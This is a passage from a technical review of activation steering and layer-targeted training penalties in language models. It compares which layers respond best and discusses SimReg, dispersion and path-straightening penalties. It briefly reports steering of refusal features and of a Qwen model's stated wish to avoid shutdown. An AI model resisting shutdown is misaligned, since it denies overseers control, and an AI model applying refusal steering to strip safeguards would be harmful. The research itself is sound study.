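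Their main comparison holds the layer fixed and adjusts each method's strength until a judge model rates the text's coherence at 80 out of 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, a difference-of-means vector at layer 16 gave a trait score of 49.8. A vector trained to reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations scored 87.9 at the same layer, 38 points higher. Adding trained vectors at every layer raised the score to 98.9, so it may be unnecessary to restrict steering to one best layer.

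Heyman and Vandeputte also reproduce the layers that Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used to make models follow instructions about format and language. Across 26 instructions and four models, the layer is exactly halfway through the network in 68 of 104 cases. This may reflect a default setting as much as a real advantage to steering there. The more informative exceptions include writing in capital letters, where the layer was 27 of 32 in Phi-3-mini and 29 of 32 in Mistral-7B, but 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, it was layer 9 for bullet lists and layer 39 for highlighted sections. Stolfo and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each input. Heyman and Vandeputte later scored coherence at between 86 and 96 out of 100 across the four models.

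### Image tokens early, factual answers late

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-Next 7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. It converts a picture into image tokens, which a 32-layer language model processes together with the text. For each of 50 random pairs of picture classes, the researchers subtracted one class's average image-token activation from the other's and added the difference at every image token. When they steered the activations for a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, still set outdoors.

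They tried a range of strengths at several layers, and a judge model rated each answer's coherence and its movement towards the target class. Earlier layers gave the better combination. To find out why, the researchers set the activations of all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This ruined the answers in early layers, but after layer 12 (0.38) it had almost no effect on their coherence. They infer that the text tokens have by then collected what they need from the image. Coherence is an imperfect test of that, since a model can write fluently about an image it no longer has access to. But the explanation fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that editing an earlier token stops mattering around the middle of the network. The advantage of early layers therefore applies to steering at the image tokens, and a vector added at the text tokens could work best at a later layer.

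Factual answers show the opposite pattern. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". For each type of question, Billa chose a frequent answer and made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for the other prompts from the average for prompts with that answer. Billa then measured how much this vector raised the chosen answer's probability on the other prompts. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, steering worked only in late layers. In a demonstration that turned the answer "London" into "Paris", the vector worked at layer 22 of Gemma (0.85) and layer 13 of the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B (0.81), but had no effect at the middle layer of either model.

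Billa kept the vectors at their natural length at each layer and measured side effects as the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts, but did not score fluency. Dividing the gain in probability by this divergence gives one measure of selectivity. For sequences such as the days of the week, the ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at the recommended late layer and 0.094 in the middle. The intended effects were not equal across layers, so the ratios exaggerate or understate the difference by an unknown amount. A longer vector might also have had an effect at layer 13.

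The task probably matters more than the steering strength here. Billa measured the probability of a single next word, which a vector added at a late layer can raise directly. Refusal affects a whole answer, and in Llama-3.2-1B a difference-of-means vector for refusal did work at the middle layer.

Billa also added small random vectors at each layer and measured how much the logits changed per unit of vector length. In Gemma-2-2B, steering worked better at layers where the logits changed less, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 for five types of question. Much of this correlation may arise because both measures change with depth, since activations usually get longer towards the output. Even so, the layer most sensitive to random vectors would have been a poor choice for steering.

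### Sparse-autoencoder features near the output

Steering at late layers works less well when the aim is to make a model refuse more often. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with directions learned by sparse autoencoders. They selected features linked to refusal and looked for the smallest coefficient at which each feature raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. The table shows how many features did not produce that increase at any coefficient up to 20. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which had two autoencoders, it gives the result for the smaller one.

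| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.77 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 0.85 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 0.92 | No usable figure |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.48 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 0.72 | 0% |

The researchers used the same coefficients at every layer. They discarded answers that were very short, repetitive or improbable, but did not grade the fluency of the rest. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, coherence collapsed, and they left that layer out of their main conclusions.

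These results show that steering gets harder in Gemma's late layers, but not that it becomes impossible. Features that failed at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B changed the refusal rate when the researchers subtracted them strongly, so larger positive coefficients might have reached the threshold. The researchers also counted refusals crudely, by searching for stock phrases, and found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge recognised.

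Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse at layer 24 to activation length, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24. In their set-up, the same coefficient produces a proportionally larger push when activations are longer. But if the activations and the push both became 2.5 times as long, the push stayed the same size relative to the activations, and the collapse needs another explanation.

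Each layer also has its own autoencoder and features, so the comparison changes the steering directions along with the depth. The researchers tested nothing earlier than a depth of 0.47, so they can conclude that steering in Gemma works better in the middle than at the end, but not that it works better in the middle than at the beginning. In Llama, the two depths hardly differed, with the average feature needing a coefficient of 6.1 at layer 15 and 6.7 at layer 23.

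### Different profiles in different models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating single words. A model normally learns such a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. The researchers compressed the examples into a vector and inserted it into the model's activations as it processed a prompt without examples. They tested two kinds of vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and they added it to the existing activation. A task vector is the activation that follows a set of worked examples, and it replaced the existing activation.

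The original studies had reported success in clusters of early and middle layers. A later study that tested every layer found that the best range varied widely between models and tasks, and that some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average, so their performance depended heavily on the choice of layer.

Strength mattered too. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy obtained with five worked examples in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over strengths from 0.5 to 64 and over the number of attention heads raised this to 52%. For task vectors, which have no strength to tune, the figure was 35%. The 52% is optimistic because the researchers kept the best result on 50 test pairs from a search that, in a 32-layer model, covers 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads. They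 scored only whether the most likely next token was correct, not fluency.

Where within a layer a steering vector works can also differ between models. In one comparison, the vector is the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and the original, multiplied by a strength factor, so its length before scaling varies by layer. The score is how much closer the output probabilities move to those of the fine-tuned model, and fluency is not measured separately. Adding the vector to the attention output, before the MLP block, affects a Llama model at many depths and most strongly in the middle, but it hardly affects a Gemma model after the first layer. Adding it after the MLP block instead restores the effect in Gemma, including in the middle layers.

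Something inside Gemma's MLP blocks seems to suppress the steering vector. The two models use different activation functions, the nonlinear step inside each MLP block, but the terms through which these functions would act on the vector are similar in size in both models, so the cause remains unknown. A researcher who tested each layer of Gemma by adding the vector only before the MLP block would wrongly conclude that the middle layers cannot be steered.

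*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* reports that even within a single model, the effective layers depend strongly on the concept being steered, and that testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would work well at another layer.

### Strength and the apparent best layer

A sweep across layers can favour the middle just because of the strengths it tests. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared early, middle and late layers in three models that handle both images and text. The researchers chose the range of strengths using a few trial prompts at the middle layers, then used that range at all the layers. Suppose the useful strengths were 1 to 3 at an early layer, 4 to 8 at a middle layer and 10 to 20 at a late one. A range of 4 to 8 would garble the text at the early layer and do little at the late one.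 The middle layer would come out best even if all three worked equally well at their own best strength.

Testing several strengths at every layer removes this bias but takes more computation. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a full sweep takes 110 runs, five per layer, and a filter rejects settings that make the text disfluent. Layers 14 to 18 worked best for some behaviours in a Qwen model. At some other layers, no strength passed the filter, so a single badly chosen strength doesn't explain their poor results. Steering at any layer barely changed Qwen's survival instinct, its stated wish to avoid being shut down.

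The table summarizes the sweeps. "Natural length" means the vector kept the length it had when the researchers computed it at that layer.

| Study | Model and target | Best relative depth | Normalisation and strength | Text quality checked in the sweep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, seven behaviours | 0.35–0.41 | Natural length across layers, fixed multiplier | No |
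| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, refusal | About 0.4 | Average length of the differences, fixed multiplier | No |
| Minder and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning topic | 0.5, of four depths | Layer's activation length, strength tuned | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, as listed by Heyman and Vandeputte | Llama-3.1-8B, three traits | 0.5 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Chen and colleagues, as listed by Heyman and Vandeputte | Qwen2.5-7B, three traits | 0.57–0.71 | Not listed | Not listed |
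| *Sweep Less, Steer More* | Qwen, some behaviours | Layers 14–18 | Several strengths per layer | Yes |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-Next 7B, image tokens | Earlier layers | Several strengths per layer | Yes |
| Billa | Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B, one-word facts | 0.81–0.85 | Natural length | No, but side effects measured |
| Khan and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, refusal features | 0.48, of two depths | Same coefficients at both layers | Broken text removed |
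| Da Silva and colleagues | Up to 36 models, word tasks | Varies widely | Strength searched for function vectors only | No |

For traits and ways of answering, the best depths run from about 0.35 to 0.7 of the way through the network. They fall outside that range when the target is a single factual word or the vector is added to image tokens, so a recommended depth is of little use without the target and the token positions. Only three of the sweeps both adjusted the strength at each layer and checked the text. The two that steered behaviour or topic in text point to middle layers, and the one that steered image tokens points to earlier ones. The Llama 2 sweeps neither adjusted the strength at each layer nor checked the text, but Minder and colleagues, who tested points a quarter of the network apart, could not have distinguished their peak near 0.4 from one at 0.5.

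## Training a change into one layer

A steering vector leaves the network's weights fixed. Researchers can also train a network towards a new geometry by applying a training signal at one layer and letting the weights adapt. They choose the last layer more often for this training than for steering, although few have compared several layers.

### Which weights a penalty reaches

Most of these methods add a geometric penalty to the ordinary training loss:

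$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,R(h_\ell).$$

Here $R$ measures some property of the activations at layer $\ell$, such as how similar they are to one another, and $\lambda$ sets how much that property counts. King and colleagues' curvature penalty has this form. The penalty's gradient for the weights $W_k$ of layer $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial W_k} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial h_\ell}\,\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial W_k} \quad (k \le \ell), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial W_k} = 0 \quad (k > \ell).$$

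In a 32-layer model, a penalty at layer 8 directly changes only the first eight layers. The other 24 adjust only through the task loss, and they may rearrange the activations again, so a shape imposed at layer 8 could be gone by the output.

Training can satisfy a penalty at the last layer by changing the weights in any or all of the 32 layers. "Penalising the last layer" therefore describes where researchers measure the geometry, not which weights change. Steering at the last layer, by contrast, leaves all earlier activations unchanged.

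### SimReg: separating contexts by the next token

A model has to predict "walls" after both "The cat jumps over" and "A child paints near", though the two phrases have little in common. *SimReg* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty that encourages similar activations at positions with the same next token and different activations at positions with different next tokens.

For position $i$ in a text, let $P_i$ be the positions followed by the same token as position $i$, including $i$ itself, and let $N_i$ be all the others. The similarity of two activations $e_i$ and $e_j$, and the penalty for position $i$, are

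$$\phi_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{\cos(e_i, e_j)}{\tau}\right), \qquad L_i^{\text{sr}} = \log\sum_{j\in N_i}\phi_{ij} - \log\sum_{j\in P_i}\phi_{ij}.$$

The total loss at that position is the next-token loss plus $\lambda\log(1+\exp(L_i^{\text{sr}}))$, which keeps the added term above zero. Setting $\tau$ to 0.01 worked well in models of every size. The best $\lambda$ was about 10 in the smallest model and rose to about 20 in the largest.

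Because $\tau$ is so small, a single term dominates the second sum. Each activation has a cosine of 1 with itself, so it contributes $e^{100}$. Another position with the same next token and a cosine of 0.9 contributes $e^{90}$, about 22,000 times less, so moving those two activations closer together hardly lowers the penalty. The first sum has no such dominant term, so the penalty works almost entirely by pushing apart the most similar activations that have different next tokens.

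Sun and colleagues trained four models with the Llama architecture and one mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token. They trained the smallest on about 13 billion tokens and the others on about 52 billion. The table shows average accuracy on nine sets of test questions, and perplexity on held-out text at the best $\lambda$ they tried.

| Model | Accuracy without SimReg | Accuracy with SimReg | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
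|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 43.06 | 44.10 | 15.06 | 14.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 47.51 | 48.65 | 10.72 | 10.41 |
| 3 billion | 50.00 | 50.96 | 9.70 | 9.44 |
| 7 billion | 51.45 | 52.67 | 8.99 | 8.78 |
| Mixtral-8×1B | 50.41 | 51.69 | Not listed | Not listed |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised memory use by 0.5% and barely changed the time per step. As intended, it also lowered the average cosine between activations, from 0.49 to 0.35 in one sample text and from 0.45 to 0.33 in another.

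The accuracy gains look steady across model sizes, but the perplexity gain shrinks from 5.4% in the smallest of the four models to 2.3% in the largest. More than half of the largest model's accuracy gain comes from a 5.7-point rise on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without SimReg, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on BoolQ than the 350-million-parameter one, so BoolQ seems to be a noisy measure for these models, and the perplexity figures are better evidence that the method helps.

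### The placement test

Sun and colleagues applied the penalty at different depths of a one-billion-parameter model to find where it worked best. Applying it in the middle layers brought only "negligible performance gains", and the last layer alone was enough for efficient training.

They suggest that activations in the middle layers blend information from many earlier tokens, so similarity between them depends little on any one word. A related reason is that later positions still use the middle-layer activation at "over" through attention, and may need the information that the sentence is about a cat. After the last layer, the activation at "over" is used only to predict "walls".

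Their theory also suggests why distance matters more near the output. They bound how much the gap between two tokens' scores, $g$, can differ between two activations:

$$|g(e_p) - g(e_q)| \le \sqrt{2}\,L_P\,\|e_p - e_q\|,$$

where $L_P$ limits how far the rest of the network can stretch a difference. At the last layer, the rest of the network is little more than the unembedding matrix. At a middle layer it includes many more layers, so $L_P$ can be much larger, and the distance between two activations then says less about the scores.

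The middle-layer penalty produced a negligible gain, but Sun and colleagues do not report that it made the model worse, so the test does not show that the middle layers resist reshaping. It would help to know how far the activations there moved. The paper also describes no separate search for $\lambda$ and $\tau$ at each depth, so the settings may have suited the last layer better than the others.

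### Spreading all the activations apart

A simpler penalty does not depend on the next token. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines dispersion as the average of one minus the cosine over all pairs of activations. In several model families, the final activations were more dispersed for text that the model predicted well. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the early layers showed no clear link between dispersion and prediction, and the link grew stronger with depth.

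Li and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Small with an extra term that rewards dispersion at the final layer. On encyclopaedia text, the term lowered perplexity after 1,000 steps from 111.3 to 108.2 at the highest learning rate they tried, but only from 83.0 to 82.0 at the lowest, which gave the best results without the term. The gain was larger when they mixed encyclopaedia text with Python code and rewarded only the distance between the two kinds of text. At the lowest learning rate, this lowered perplexity from 166.9 to 155.2 on the encyclopaedia text and from 22.1 to 20.5 on the code.

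Models have perplexities this high only at the very start of training, so the term may speed up early learning without improving the finished model. The main training experiments use only the final layer. The correlations make the final layer a sensible first choice, but they can't show that it is the best one.

Li and colleagues also found that contexts followed by the same ten tokens moved further apart during ordinary training, while the loss fell. SimReg is meant to bring contexts with the same next token together, but at a $\tau$ of 0.01 it hardly does, so it conflicts with this finding less than it seems to. The main thing the two penalties share is that they push activations apart, which probably accounts for most of their benefit.

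### Moving a large turn to the layer before

In many language models, the middle layers turn the activation only slightly and the last layer turns it a lot. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, suspected that such models rely too much on the last layer and too little on the middle. They measured the turn at each layer as

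$$\Psi_\ell = \frac{1 - \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)}{2}.$$

The difference between the last layer's value and the previous layer's grows during training. In Pythia-1B, it was 0.010 a fifth of the way through training and 0.112 at the end.

The obvious remedy is to penalise $\Psi$ at the last layer. When Shibata and colleagues did this, the last layer's turn shrank but the large turn moved to the layer before it. They therefore penalised all the layers, with weights that can increase towards the output:

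$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\,\Psi_\ell, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{e^{\alpha\ell}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha k}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ every layer has the same weight. With $\alpha = 1$ the last layer has about 63% of the total, and with $\alpha = 3$ about 95%.

The experiments used models of 170 million, 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. With $\alpha = 1$, average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 47.5 to 48.5 in the smallest model, from 55.8 to 56.2 in the middle one and from 60.2 to 60.8 in the largest. Equal weights did nearly as well in the smallest model, scoring 48.3.

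That difference of 0.2 is too small to show that the penalty should be concentrated on the last layers. When Shibata and colleagues trained the smallest model from ten random starting points, the scores without the penalty ranged from 47.3 to 48.5. The penalty raised the score in seven of the ten pairs of runs, by 0.41 on average, so the full-point gain in the main comparison came from a favourable starting point.

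The penalty also shifted little of the last layer's work to the middle layers. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, the angle of the last layer's turn fell from about 32 degrees to 5, but most earlier layers turned the activation only slightly more. At layer 14 of 30, the angle rose from about 22 degrees to 23. Shrinking the last layer's turn may therefore improve the model for some other reason.

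Penalizing every layer also uses more memory than penalizing one, because training has to keep all the activations. The increase was 8.5% in the smallest model and 35.6% in the largest.

### Straightening the path at the last layer

Semantic Tube Prediction, the method that Huang and colleagues used to straighten the path of a Llama model's last activations, picks three token positions at random, $s < r < t$, and adds

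$$R = 1 - \cos(h_t - h_r,\; h_r - h_s).$$

King and colleagues' penalty applies to neighbouring steps, but these positions can be far apart. The penalty can therefore straighten the path overall while still allowing it to bend between one token and the next.

With this method, a model trained to write regular expressions on one sixteenth of the examples was as accurate as one fine-tuned in the usual way on the full set. The researchers repeated the smaller set more often to make up for the missing training steps, so the method saves data but not computation. The best $\lambda$ was usually between 0.01 and 0.08, and accuracy fell quickly above the best value.

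Huang and colleagues tried many variations on the penalty, all at the last layer. One penalised the angles between neighbouring steps, much as King and colleagues did, and was less accurate than the version with random positions. So even at the same layer, two ways of straightening the same path can affect accuracy differently.

In *Semantic Step Prediction*, a small follow-up from a university course, Yuan (2026) used different token positions, inserting a marker between the steps of worked maths solutions and straightening the path of the activations from marker to marker. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column is the squared error in predicting the activation at the next marker by continuing in a straight line, divided by that activation's squared length.

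| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 0.955 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.0% | 0.600 |
| With straightening at random tokens | 66.9% | 0.226 |
| With straightening at step markers | 73.0% | 0.006 |

The markers made the path far easier to extrapolate with no loss of accuracy, while random positions lowered accuracy by six points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This contradicts Huang and colleagues, who improved accuracy on the same kind of problem with random positions. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, because Yuan describes a weight of 1, which is 12 to 100 times the weights that usually worked best for Huang and colleagues.

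Straightening the path did not make the model better at maths than ordinary fine-tuning did, and smoothness did not distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. A penalty can greatly change a layer's geometry without changing the behaviour researchers care about, so a large geometric change is weak evidence that the layer was a useful choice.

### One trained vector at a time

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of layers in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze a model's weights, added a vector $s_\ell$ to the output of one layer and trained only that vector to improve the model's maths, without a geometric penalty. They repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

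They used reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program checks the answers. Training then follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - b)\,\nabla_{s_\ell}\log\pi(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of attempt $y$ at problem $x$, $r$ is its reward and $b$ is the average reward for that problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and four of the 16 attempts are correct, $b$ is 0.25. The correct attempts then have a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the correct ones more likely.

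In this design, training sets the vector's length as well as its direction, which avoids a problem with many steering sweeps. The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems. The models sampled each token according to its probability, except in the second row, where they always took the most likely one. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Vector added at | Qwen (28 layers) | Llama (32 layers) |
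|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Nowhere, most likely token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| First layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Nowhere, all weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

A vector at any single layer improved on the starting score. In both models, the best single layer gave about nine tenths of the gain from vectors at all the layers together. That layer was at a relative depth of about 0.6 in Qwen and 0.3 in Llama, but neither peak is sharp. In Qwen, a vector at any one layer from 4 to 21 scored between 36 and 41.

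Part of the gain comes from making the model less random. Without any training, always taking the most likely token adds 10.5 points in Qwen and 9.8 in Llama, compared with total gains of 25.8 and 13.0 from the best vector. When Sinii and colleagues tested the trained vectors this way, single-layer vectors at several layers in Qwen did slightly better than vectors in all the layers together, with layer 15 scoring 43.9 against 42.6. They suggest that training a single vector finds the right mechanism but can't reduce the randomness enough by itself.

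Layers 24 and 25 in Qwen did much worse than the rest, scoring 21.1 and 38.2. The rescaling step at the start of layer 25 caused the drop, since a vector trained just after that step recovered most of the lost score. Someone who tested only every eighth layer could have landed on layer 24 and concluded that the whole region was useless.

In Qwen, the last layer's vector mainly makes the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt, without the vector, improved the score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer gain. In Llama, the word was "Step".

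Vectors trained at the other layers can have similar effects on the output. In Qwen, Sinii and colleagues measured the average change each vector made to the final activation. The changes from any two layers before the last had a cosine of at least 0.75, while the last layer's change had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. These similar effects come from different intermediate changes, however, since the effect of an early vector was nearly at right angles to the vectors trained at much later layers.

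### How the objective affects the best layer

| Study | What training rewards | Layer | Were other layers tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Different activations for different next tokens | Last | Yes, with negligible gains in the middle |
| Li and colleagues | Activations that are far apart | Last | Not in the main experiments |
| Shibata and colleagues | Small turns between layers | All, mostly the last ones | Last alone, which moved the large turn |
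| Huang and colleagues | A straight path between distant tokens | Last | No, only other forms of the penalty |
| King and colleagues | A straight path between neighbouring tokens | 7 and 8 of 12 | Yes, with higher loss but no figures |
| Sinii and colleagues | Correct maths answers | Each in turn | Yes, with the best at about 0.3 and 0.6 |

SimReg worked best at the last layer, but that layer was one of the worst places for a maths vector. The two results are compatible because the objectives require different things from the network. SimReg's target depends only on the next token, which the last activation determines. SimReg's gradient also reaches every layer, so the whole network can help produce the new geometry.

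A maths solution depends on hundreds of tokens, and the right token changes at every step. A fixed vector added after the last layer can make an answer start with "To", but it can't determine whether the next step should be adding or multiplying. If the vector is added after a middle layer, the later layers can adapt its effect to the context. Training changes only the vector, so it has to go where the frozen layers can use it.

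This suggests that an objective about the next token belongs near the output when the whole network can learn, and that an objective about a long answer belongs earlier when the weights are frozen. The first conclusion rests on a placement test on a single one-billion-parameter model, and the second on tests of two models in one subject. King and colleagues' claim about the middle layers concerns how much the geometry can change before predictions get worse. Neither test directly supports that claim, because Sun and colleagues looked for the layer where a penalty brings the largest gain, and Sinii and colleagues looked for the layer where a vector does.

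## Why middle layers might respond most

When researchers steer a language model's traits or ways of answering, they tend to get the largest effect between about one third and two thirds of the way through its layers. There are at least five possible reasons. The middle layers may hold the most usable abstract content. A change made there may come late enough to survive and early enough for the remaining layers to act on it. A vector of fixed length may have less effect in later layers because activations grow. The geometry of the middle layers may tolerate changes better. Researchers may also find a peak there partly because they look there. Several of these reasons can be true at once, and some can explain only why the effect is weaker on one side of the peak.

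### Abstract content

A steering vector for politeness can work only if some direction in the activations represents politeness and the later layers respond to it. Early in the network, the model may not have computed anything so abstract yet, and near the end it may already have converted politeness into scores for particular words. If this explains why middle layers respond most, steering should work best at the layers where a simple classifier can detect the property, and the best layer should vary with the property.

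In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's activations as embeddings for 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering or ranking texts. They tested models including Pythia, Llama 3, the bidirectional model BERT, and Mamba, which has no attention. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

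They suggest that these layers have discarded surface detail while keeping the information that the tasks need. As a measure of such compression, they calculated how widely the activations of one prompt's tokens spread:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the activations. In Pythia, this entropy dips in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger models. But a single very long activation can produce a dip by itself. If 20 activations have equal length and are all at right angles, the entropy is 3.0. If one of them becomes 30 times as long as the others, it falls to 0.16. The first token has an unusually long activation through most of GPT-2 XL, so part of the dip in models like it may come from one token.

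Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a peak where Skean and colleagues found a dip. The two results are compatible because they describe different clouds of points. Cheng and colleagues took only the last token's activation from each of 10,000 passages and estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying inside it. If points fill $d$ dimensions evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, which gives

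$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d},$$

where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ratio of 1.41 indicates two dimensions and a ratio of 1.07 indicates ten.

All five models have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 numbers, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, the dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT, it peaked later, at layers 17 to 23. An untrained model had no such peak, and the dimension stayed low on text with shuffled words.

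Within the peak, classifiers reached or came close to their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and nonsensical sentences, while sentence length became harder to recover. Accuracy on sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there and stayed high through to the output. If readable content were enough for steering, late layers should work as well as middle ones. Content can therefore explain why early layers do badly, but not why steering gets worse after the middle layers.

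Skean and colleagues did find that the last layer performed worse than the middle layers. This may be partly because they used clustering and ranking tasks, which depend on the distances between activations, whereas a trained classifier can ignore whatever distorts those distances. The middle layers were also not best in every model. Four vision transformers kept improving at image classification up to the last layer, but a fifth, trained to predict the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle as the language models did. The researchers conclude that this kind of training produces the peak in the middle.

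Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, found even less regularity and concluded that "no fixed depth rule transfers". They tested 25 fairly small models on 13 datasets. The best layer was an early one in 61.1% of runs when they averaged the activations of all the tokens, but a late one in 66.8% when they used the special summary token that some models place at the start of a text. In bidirectional models, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average. In four small GPT-type models, tested only on multiple-choice questions, the gap was 1.6 points. Picking the layer by intrinsic dimension alone gave results 0.9 points worse than using the last layer, though this test used bidirectional models and Cheng and colleagues studied GPT-type ones.

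Brain research offers some indirect support for the middle layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they support an advantage for intermediate layers. Most of these studies fit a linear map from a model's activations to a person's brain responses. Like a classifier, such a map shows what can be read from a layer, but the best layers for reading are often not the best for steering.

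*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) provides more direct evidence by editing separate components of a steering vector. One component represented a verb's preference between "gave the book to Mary" and "gave Mary the book". Editing it at layer 5 or later changed which form the model chose. Editing another component, an error signal, had no effect at layer 10 but did from layer 15 onwards. The content explanation predicts this kind of difference, because a model can't respond to a property until the layers that use it have the information they need.

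### Timing

A change also has to last until a later layer uses it. Suppose a model uses a property at layers 14 to 20, and each layer before 14 shrinks any change to that property by a tenth. By layer 14, a change made at layer 3 will have shrunk to 31% of its original size, and one made at layer 12 to 81%. A change made at layer 24 comes too late. With these invented numbers, steering works best in the middle even if the property is equally readable at every layer.

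Later layers can cancel a change by adding its opposite, or they can recompute the property from unaltered tokens and use that result instead. Either way, the timing explanation predicts that early changes fade and that repeating them in later layers restores their effect.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, measured this fading in a 12-layer vision transformer trained only to label images. At each layer, Sanghavi trained a linear probe to estimate how far each patch of the scene was from the camera. For 20 pairs of images with very different distances, Sanghavi then replaced only the part of the activation that lay along the probe's direction $\hat w_L$:

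$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w_L)\,\hat w_L + (h^{*}\cdot\hat w_L)\,\hat w_L,$$

where $h^{*}$ comes from the other image. The table shows how much of the change the probes at later layers still detected.

| Changed at layer | One layer on | Two layers on | Four layers on | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 32.3% | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 76.4% | 39.9% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
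| 11 | 48.3% | – | – | 48.3% |

A change at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later, while a change at layer 1 kept only 12%. Comparing layers 5 and 8 is more informative, because the probes read distance equally well at both, with an average error of about 88 centimetres. The change at layer 8 lasted better at first, but after four layers the two changes had kept almost the same share of their effect, at 16.6% and 18.1%.

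Some of this fading may come from the probes rather than from overwriting. Each layer has its own probe, and if two neighbouring probes point in different directions, the second will miss part of a change that is still fully present. If the cosine between them were 0.12 and their scales were similar, an intact change would seem to have lost 88% of its effect. Sanghavi also measured only the probe readings, not whether the image labels changed. The results therefore suggest that early changes fade, but they can't show that late changes have too few layers left to act. At layer 12, the change made at layer 11 was the strongest of all.

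In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) saw similar fading in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. They had the model rate short stories from 0 to 10 for emotions such as happiness. Adding a probe's direction for happiness at a single layer, about a quarter of the way through the model, shifted the probe readings there, but the shift disappeared within a few layers and the ratings did not change. When they added the probe directions at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

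But in the same study, vectors built by subtracting average activations worked at a single layer. So fading must depend on the direction of the change as well as its depth. A probe's direction is trained to predict the ratings, and the later layers may use a different direction.

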